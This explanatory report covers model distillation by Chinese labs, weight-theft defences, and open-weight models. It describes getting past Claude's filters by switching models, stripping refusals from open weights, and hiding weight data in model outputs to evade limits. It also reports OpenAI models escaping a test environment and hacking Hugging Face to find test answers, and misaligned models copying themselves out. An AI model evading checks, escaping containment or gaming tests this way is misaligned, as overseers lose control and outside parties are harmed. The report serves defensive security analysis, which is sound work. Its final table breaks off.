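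Refusals transfer if the distiller includes them in the training data. A company that filters out all of Claude's refusals will not pass on Claude's caution, though it can add its own safeguards. Anthropic's unqualified claim that its safeguards do not transfer is therefore too strong, and its earlier wording, that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" them, is easier to defend. If the distiller publishes the distilled model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards.

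Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, made hacking challenges from public collections of software flaws and wanted a strong American model to solve them, so that its own model could learn from the solutions. Anthropic reports that when Claude Fable's filters blocked this plan, Zhipu turned to two models whose safeguards it considered weaker. It used another American company's best model to solve the challenges, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions.

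The campaign came shortly before Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned at the end of September that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. If that is right, Zhipu got this hacking ability even though Fable's filters kept Fable's answers from it. How much of the ability came from distillation and how much from Zhipu's own training is unknown.

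### The American government's advisory

The US government made its own accusations on 8 September 2026, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The NSA is the country's electronic intelligence agency, and CISA helps to defend its computer networks. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

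The seven companies in Anthropic's September report include Xiaomi and SenseTime instead of StepFun. The agencies drew on activity against several American developers, so their list need not match Anthropic's.

According to the agencies, the companies accessed the models through the developers' own programming interfaces, cloud providers, and services that offer many developers' models through one connection and strip out customer details. They also used proxy resellers and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of employees to share. If one route closed, their software switched to another.

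The agencies recommended detecting suspicious accounts and behaviour, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing information among AI developers, cloud providers and resellers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that nobody has said who would organise this sharing among competitors, or what legal protection they would have.

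The advisory is unusually specific, but some of its dates conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they do not say so. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published.

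### The dispute over how much it matters

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development strategy, which they infer from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. Campaigns that used thousands of accounts are good evidence that the companies valued American models' answers, but weak evidence that their own models depend on those answers. Measuring the contribution would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, and the companies have published no such comparison. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* similarly points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured distillation's role in the Chinese industry as a whole.

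Anthropic and OpenAI also have an interest in making these accusations, because the Chinese companies compete with them, often at lower prices. In February Anthropic cited the campaigns to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, on the grounds that large-scale distillation also needs such chips. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a sceptical reaction online. In 2025 Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries to train its models. The settlement makes Anthropic's complaint look hypocritical to many people, but it isn't evidence that the account data is false.

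China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless. It said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, observes that the ministry did not answer the specific allegations and that, as far as is publicly known, the companies did not either.

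Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, had defended Alibaba earlier. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote him calling the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper. Three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to make its Kimi K3 model. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a leading model in 15 days, since Fable was released publicly on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) also reports that experts criticized officials for justifying the charge poorly and argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

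Xian left out the three days in June when Fable was first available. Even with those days included, the dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. They do leave time for a last round of fine-tuning, which can be quick. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that K3 was distilled, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. The agencies later repeated the charge, but Anthropic's September report describes attempts on Fable by only one company, Zhipu.

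In April, Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as hosts got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A company that relied entirely on answers from other developers' models would have trouble if it could no longer get them. But a distilled model keeps the abilities it has already gained, and it can be used to train the next model.

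The evidence of large-scale distillation is strong, since several hosts reported it independently and Anthropic traced some accounts to particular employees. The companies that did it probably saved time and money. The stronger claim that their models would be unremarkable without it remains unproven.

### Defences and what they cost honest customers

The most direct defence is to hide the reasoning. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which removes many of the steps a student model would learn from. Honest customers lose those steps too. A programmer whose software fails can no longer see exactly where the model went wrong, and someone who relies on Claude for legal analysis has less to check.

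Hiding a model's reasoning also fails if users can make the model write it out, as Moonshot and DeepSeek did with Claude. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic responded by stopping new API accounts from changing the parts of a conversation that led to Claude's reasoning. This will probably inconvenience some honest developers who edit conversations for other reasons, such as shortening them to save money.

Identity checks make it more expensive to open thousands of accounts. In February Anthropic tightened them for students, security researchers and startups, because distillers often posed as members of these groups. The checks therefore most burden people who may have little paperwork to prove who they are. They also don't prevent someone from saving the conversations of a reseller's genuine customers, as is already happening.

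Anthropic uses extraction filters to detect suspicious requests, and its investigators look for links between accounts. Signs of distillation include a huge volume of requests, repetitive prompts and a narrow range of subjects, but a company comparing models before buying one may show all of these. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, though a business moving its work from another provider may do the same. If a filter blocks such a customer by mistake, the customer at least knows that something is wrong.

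The agencies suggest altering answers without warning suspected distillers, either by giving shallower reasoning or by taking a different but still correct route to the answer. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a more technical version, which adjusts the teacher model's word choices so that the text still makes sense to a reader but is less useful for training a student model. The teacher loses more accuracy as the effect on the student gets stronger.

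Secrecy makes sense against a distiller, who would otherwise switch accounts. But as SecureWorld notes, honest heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers too. The agencies want hosts to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes, which works only if the host recognises these users. Fable's filters are fairer because Anthropic tells users when a weaker model has answered.

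Distillers may also be better than honest customers at noticing altered answers. The agencies report that the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for testing the quality of the answers they collect, partly to detect such countermeasures. By contrast, a small business that asks Claude for a sales forecast has nothing to compare it with.

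## Protecting the weights from theft

Customers of a hosted-only model never hold a copy of the weights, but the developer must still run the model on machines that answer requests from the internet. A stolen copy is easy to use. The American research organisation RAND points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the thief needs only suitable computers and the model's design, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The report cites an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

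### Counting the holders

Suppose that every organisation with a copy of the weights has a 2% chance of losing it in a given year, and that the losses are independent of each other. With *n* holders,

chance of at least one loss = 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If each holder of the weights independently has a 2% chance of having them stolen, the chance of at least one theft is about 18% with ten holders and 87% with a hundred. A single theft is enough to end the developer's control over the weights, because the thief can publish the file.

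In practice, holders' risks are not independent, because many holders use the same software and one flaw could expose several of them at once. If each holder's own risk stays at 2%, this lowers the chance of at least one loss, because more of the losses happen together. With ten holders, that chance would be 2% if they always lost their copies in the same year and 20% if no two ever did.

Some holders are also less secure than others, so a developer that hands out copies depends heavily on its least secure recipient. If nine holders each have a 0.5% chance of having their copy stolen and a tenth has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is about 14%, assuming the thefts are independent. Without the tenth holder, it is about 4.4%.

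Keeping the weights in one place also leads thieves to focus on it. But this would cancel the benefit of having fewer holders only if the sole host were about nine times as likely to have the weights stolen as each of ten equal holders.

A hosted-only model can still have several holders. If a developer runs its model in its own data centres and through three cloud companies, four organisations hold the weights, which by the same formula gives a 7.8% chance. The risk at a big cloud company may well be lower than the assumed 2%, but its systems and staff are still extra routes to the weights. A developer can rely less on cloud companies by building its own data centres, but then it has to guard the buildings. Anthropic, which is building some, added their physical security to its published safety goals in October 2026.

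### What has leaked so far

In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its language model LLaMA with researchers it had approved. By 8 March, The Verge had reported that the model had leaked online. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. RAND cites both leaks in counting one known case, "and arguably two", of a leading model leaking irreversibly.

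Both developers had given copies of their weights to outsiders, which a hosted-only developer does not do. The leaks are therefore good evidence that hosting removes one route to the weights, but they show little about how well a host can stop intruders from stealing them.

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights from a leading developer's servers. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying is hard to notice and a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet. National security experts told RAND that, of the attacks they knew of by the most capable states, the vast majority had never become public.

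Developers have had other security failures. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally revealed information about Mythos Preview and then the source code of Claude Code. Outsiders began using Mythos Preview itself in April, but they did not obtain its weights.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to their test. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that OpenAI took several days to notice. A model can attack outside computers over a network without its weights moving, and nobody reported that these weights had moved. The incident is still relevant to theft because OpenAI had meant to seal the test environment off from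 the internet.

### RAND's routes and levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from AI companies, and identified 38 routes to a model's weights. It sorted them into nine groups:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system
- attacks specific to AI
- gaining access to protected data or networks
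- physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery

RAND defines theft broadly, so it counts distillation among the attacks specific to AI. Strong defenses against one group of attacks do not make up for weak defenses against another, since a company that encrypts its servers perfectly can still lose the weights to an employee who takes a bribe.

RAND then defined five security levels based on which attackers each should usually stop. Each level also requires the measures from all the levels below it.

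| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Keep a log of who uses sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Store weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Let staff use the weights only through software that resists copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Limit outgoing data in hardware |
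| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Store weights on a completely isolated network |

These levels rest on expert judgment, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

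AI may also have made attackers more capable since then. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the best models may now rival some of the most sophisticated groups at hacking. If so, a criminal gang with such a model could attack as capably as a state agency, and a company would need more than SL3 to stop it.

### A standard for the highest level

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, turned the top level into a draft list of requirements. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from leading AI companies. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips.

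The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. To resist such an attacker, a developer would keep its weights in "weight enclaves", isolated sections of a network that has no outside connections. Only software the developer has tested and signed could run there. Each enclave would occupy a single site, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave. Staff would carry larger amounts of data between sites on encrypted physical media, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

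The draft also counts misaligned models, which might try to copy themselves out, as a kind of insider. Many of the same barriers would hinder them, but the draft does not yet include measures specifically for them.

This network is for training models and using them inside the company. The public cannot reach any part of it, so a developer could not use it to sell access over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues argue that once AI can automate AI research, more of a leading model's value will come from use inside the company than from customers. That may be true of the very best model, but to sell it, a developer would still have to run a copy somewhere less isolated.

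Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, listed as an open question whether developers could keep running models for users at SL5. RAND exempted models in production from complete isolation and called for more research on protecting them. The strongest known protection for weights thus conflicts with selling access to the models.

### Where developers stand

AI companies do not publish independent ratings of their security, so the following are estimates. In May 2025 Thiergart judged that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an online forum post, guesses that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and finds Google DeepMind's claim to have implemented SL2 credible. A year after Thiergart's estimate, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies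 at roughly SL3.

Anthropic says it is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It introduced this standard in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Under the standard, Anthropic did not promise to stop states that target the company specifically, or insiders who can get access to the systems that process the weights. This roughly matches the outside estimates, although RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders.

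Leading developers are therefore probably protected against most criminals but not against a determined state. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* expects that, on the present course, developers will not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. Anthropic's experience suggests why progress is slow. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

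### What a host can do

A host can start by keeping few copies of the weights. RAND recommends storing them all on a small number of systems that the developer monitors, since a thief could bypass the other defences by stealing a forgotten copy from a poorly protected machine.

The host can also give its own staff an interface that lets them work with the model but never returns the weights file. Most researchers and engineers need to send the model requests or run experiments on it, and few need to read the whole file. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or infeasible. The interface reduces this conflict by letting most staff do their work without that access.

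Confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs. Ordinary encryption protects a stored file, but a computer normally has to decrypt the file to use it, and anyone who controls that computer can then read it. With confidential computing, the weights are decrypted only inside a protected part of the chip. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw this as the next important step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for some of the protection.

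Finally, a host can limit how fast data leaves. Leading models take up terabytes, while an answer to a customer is tiny. Sending one terabyte takes about 11.6 days at one megabyte per second, compared with 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second. The lower rate gives the host's security team days to notice the theft, as long as the limit applies to all outgoing connections together. Ten connections, each with its own limit of one megabyte per second, could send the terabyte in 28 hours.

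The limit also has to be high enough to carry customers' answers. If a token takes up about four bytes, one megabyte per second carries 250,000 tokens per second, which may be too little for a popular service. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic already limits outgoing data, but through its network, whereas SL4 requires the limit to be in hardware.

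### Checking answers for hidden weights

An output limit cannot distinguish a normal answer from one that contains stolen data. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider a thief who has taken control of a server running the model and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers.

This is possible because a language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word. If two words are equally likely, the choice between them can carry one bit of hidden data, and the text still reads normally. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. If a service produced a million tokens per second and each carried one hidden bit, the thief could send the whole file in about 93 days, provided accomplices collected all the answers.

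The defence is to check the server's output. A model normally uses random numbers to pick among likely words. If the host fixes and records those numbers, a second computer can repeat the calculation and check whether the server produced the right word. This works only if the thief does not also control the second computer.

The check cannot require a perfect match, because tiny rounding differences between computers sometimes change a word even without interference. A thief could hide data within the differences the host allows. Rinberg and colleagues therefore developed two ways of estimating how much runs vary without interference, so that the host can allow as little difference as possible. If checking cut the hidden data to a hundredth, the theft in the example would take 25 years instead of 93 days.

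The researchers conclude that strong protection would add little cost. But they tested their method on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, and a leading commercial service is larger and more complicated.

A host that runs such checks continuously also has to deal with false alarms. A test with a 1% chance of a false alarm each day has a 97% chance of producing at least one in a year. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) applies statistical methods that keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often someone looks at the results.

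By October 2026, Anthropic had a prototype running on its production service that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. It had also started to digitally sign its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. These checks guard only against theft through the model's answers and would not stop an employee from copying the weights file from storage.

### Locked hardware on the customer's premises

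Some customers, such as banks and armies, may not want to send their data to anyone else's servers. A developer could instead install the model on locked hardware in the customer's building. The developer would send encrypted weights and release the key only after verifying that the chip was genuine and running approved software. The key could expire, which would let the developer withdraw the model later. But the developer would not see the customer's requests unless the customer agreed to share them.

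Like John Deere's software locks, a lock on the weights has to work while someone else has the machine. Weights must be unencrypted inside the chip while it calculates, so someone with the right equipment can attack the chip. Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial AI chips leave physical attacks out of the threats they design against. An output limit also helps less when the customer controls the cables.

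Each installation gives thieves another copy of the weights to target. Suppose a developer and 20 customers each have a 2% chance of losing the weights in a year. The chance of at least one loss is then 35%. If the lock defeats nine out of ten thefts at the customers' sites, that chance falls to 5.8%, not far above the 2% for the developer alone. But this assumes the locks fail independently. They probably all use the same kind of chip, so a thief who found a flaw in it could exploit it at whichever site had the worst guards.

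Locked hardware is therefore much safer than handing over the weights as an ordinary file, but probably less safe than hosting. It suits a few trusted customers with strong physical security better than a mass market.

### Stealing the method instead of the model

A competitor that cannot steal the weights may instead steal the knowledge needed to train a similar model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier framework to training methods and other technical know-how, and lists 44 ways these can leak.

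Such methods are valuable because they reduce the computing that training requires. From 2012 to 2023, the computing needed for a language model to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, someone who stole 16 months' worth of unpublished improvements could train an equally good model with a quarter of the computing.

Stolen weights can be used immediately, while stolen methods are useful only to an organisation with enough chips, data and skilled engineers. Such an organisation, however, can apply the methods to every model it trains afterwards. A criminal gang would therefore usually prefer the weights, and a state with its own AI industry might prefer the methods.

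Most defences for weights depend on the file being large, so they do little to protect a method that fits in a few lines of code. A limit of one megabyte per second would delay a ten-kilobyte document by a hundredth of a second. An employee can also remember a method and repeat it in conversation. Thiergart describes an engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design from Google, a theft that no limit on outgoing weights would have prevented.

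Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the research into compartments, so that no employee knows all of it. This slows the research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. At the highest level, the measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

Keeping the weights private helps a little to protect a company's methods, since published weights can reveal some of them. But hosting a model instead of publishing it hardly affects how many people inside the company know those methods.

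### Who pays for security

A host has a stronger commercial reason to prevent weight theft than to prevent fraud by its customers, because a thief could use the model to compete with the host. But the host would bear only part of the damage from a theft. If criminals used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would suffer most of the harm.

Competition also discourages spending on security. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company that invests heavily in security falls behind if its competitors do not. Customers cannot easily reward the more careful company because they can see the quality of a model's answers but not how secure the company's servers are.

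Governments could change these incentives by requiring audits or reports of thefts. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) classes unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. Such a rule would matter most for hosted models, whose weights are still secret. Hosting is necessary to keep the weights secret, but the developer must also pay for the guards, chips and checks that make them hard to steal.

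## Open-weight models: when users can get a substitute

Hosting gives a developer control only over its own model. If a competitor publishes the weights of a model that can do the same job, anyone the host refuses or bans can download it instead. One such release is enough to give users a substitute, so the most permissive developer with a good enough model limits what all the others can achieve by restricting theirs.

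### AlphaFold 3: a hosted model that others rebuilt

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The model predicts the shape of proteins together with the DNA, drugs and other molecules that attach to them. DeepMind had published the weights of the previous version, but it offered AlphaFold 3 only through a free website for non-commercial research. At first each user could make ten predictions a day, and the site did not accept most possible drugs. The main reason for these restrictions was that Isomorphic planned to use the model to discover drugs itself.

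Scientists complained in an open letter that they could not check or build on the work, and DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months. Before the code came out, the Chinese company Baidu described its own version of AlphaFold 3, HelixFold3, at the end of August, and the American startup Chai Discovery released Chai-1 on 9 September. Chai Discovery said its model correctly predicted how a small molecule binds to a protein in 77% of cases on a standard test where AlphaFold 3 had scored 76%.

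On 11 November 2024, DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 3 and offered the weights to academics who applied for them. Later that month, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, which they reported to be about as accurate, under a licence that also allows commercial use. DeepMind still decided who got AlphaFold 3's weights, but drug companies could use Boltz-1 instead.

AlphaFold 3 was easier to copy than a leading language model. DeepMind's paper explained the design in detail, and the protein structures needed for training are in a public database. Developers of leading language models keep most of their methods and data secret, and training those models costs far more. Copying one would therefore usually take longer than Chai Discovery's four months, though distillation gives developers who are catching up some help that Chai Discovery did not need.

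### The leading open-weight models

Most of the strongest open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, compared with 66.4% for the hosted Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

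*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports a similar result from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose general index gave K3.1 Pro 55 points, behind Opus 5.5 with 58 but ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both with 53. No open-weight model had come so close before. However, Google and OpenAI released newer hosted models in November.

In August, Z.ai (Zhipu) released GLM-5.3, which is especially good at hacking. DeepSeek's recent models include V4 Pro and V4.1-Flash. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models, but not all of them. Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an interface, while the investor Tunguz counts a preview of the much larger Qwen 3.8 among July's open releases.

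The American models are generally smaller. Tunguz lists Inkling, which the startup Thinking Machines released in July. It has 975 billion parameters, about a third as many as Kimi K3. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Google published the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 in April 2026.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory at half a byte each, so most users have to rent hardware or pay one of the many companies that host open models. The price is often low. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that one long hacking test cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and about $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison.

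### How far behind they are

Researchers usually measure the gap in time. A six-month lag means an open model performs about as well as the best hosted models did six months before its release. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives several such estimates, and AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have produced others.

| Source | What it measured | Lag | Uncertainty |
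|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months | An average over several models |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | One model |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 8 index points | 90% interval of 7 to 11 points |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | The upper figure rests on few tests |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | One model |

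The interval for May comes from Tech Jack Solutions. Scores for single models are less certain than the average. Epoch AI scored Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 (range 148 to 159) and the hosted GPT-5.5 at 158.2 (range 155 to 166).

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched the best hosted models from four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 did only as well as a model almost seven months older. The networks had no active defenders. AISI considers this comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than short tasks. AISI's estimate of the gap for most of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months.

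How Kimi K3 compares with hosted models can depend on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one ranking of website programming. The same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found K3 well behind the newest hosted models at hacking. According to TechInformed, K3 reached step 17 on average on a simulated network, while the leading American models reached 28.5.

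Public benchmarks probably also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate may be more accurate for unfamiliar tasks.

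All these estimates leave out hosted models that developers have not released. The lag behind those models would be longer. But a criminal whom a host turns away loses access only to released models, so the shorter lag is the relevant one for misuse.

For hacking, the lag is short enough to worry about. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model it had restricted in April. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises Anthropic's tests of the two models. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%.

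### Safeguards that users can remove

A substitute is more useful to a criminal if it does not refuse, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (August 2026) reported that Waterloo engineers and the nonprofit FAR.AI had defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* (Curry, 2026) describes how quickly this was done to Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3. Vonk puts the cost for the much larger GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. Removing refusals once took expertise and patience, but WYSU public radio (2026) reports that it has recently become far easier and more popular.

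Many users would not need to remove the safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques, all of which failed against Claude with its safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but testers with less at stake got similar results. Refusals barely slowed AISI's tests of open models, and *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, published by The Decoder, reports that K3 helped with attacks without objecting. CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 were slightly more favorable. The model helped to develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but CAISI found that it might resist manipulation better than other Chinese open models.

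The most realistic demonstration is *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). Mozilla publishes repairs to its Firefox browser before they reach users, and the repairs reveal where the flaws are. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 these repairs and up to 48 hours to write attacks. It produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Once someone visited a web page, the attacker could read files on their computer. The researchers called the task a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other company running the model refused a request.

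Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the whole Firefox project, including preparation, cost more than $100,000, or at least $17,000 per version. That is too much for a casual criminal but not for an organised gang. Later attacks could also reuse the preparation. A similar effort against Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions relied on a second flaw. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.

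### Recorded harm

There is much better evidence of what open-weight models can do than of what criminals have done with them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who saw hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. These discussions show interest but do not connect the model to any particular break-in. The surveillance system in Mali, which Claude helped to design, is a clearer case because it uses AI models that run on its owners' computers.

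Cases of misuse are hard to find, partly because the victim usually cannot tell which model the attacker used. When Hugging Face discovered its July break-in, it could not tell whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open one. It found out only when OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. The small number of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

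### Attempts to make removal harder

Instead of training a model to withhold dangerous knowledge, a developer can keep that knowledge out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed documents useful for biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lost little general ability and resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, far more than earlier defences had withstood. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone included in a request.

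Moonshot tried something similar with hacking, removing material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks. The released version of K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

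Filtering works less well for hacking than for biology. Much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon is in specialised documents that a developer can identify and filter out. But most of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to repair it, and few developers would publish a model that cannot program.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to Baptista and Chen. These systems cover only Z.ai's own service. Two weeks also gives defenders little time, since many organisations take longer than that to install a security fix.

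### The marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to estimate the marginal risk of open-weight releases by comparing an open model with search engines, hosted models and other existing tools. An analyst first describes a specific threat, then estimates the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, assesses how easily defenders could adapt to it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

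The test gives different results for different harms. In 2024 the researchers judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws, because other tools could already find them and defenders could use the models too. They judged the added risk much greater for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because open image generators had made these cheap and easy to produce, and defences were poor.

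Before releasing an open-weight model, developers can compare its dangerous capabilities with those of existing models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model was weaker than OpenAI's hosted o3 model, and in biology it was at most slightly ahead of existing open models. OpenAI took this into account when it decided to publish the weights.

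A host can use the same reasoning to work out how much its restrictions achieve. The table below applies the formula *b*(1 − *s*) to three tasks, with *b* fixed at 0.8 and invented values for *s*, the share of blocked users who do the same harm elsewhere.

| Task | *s* | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
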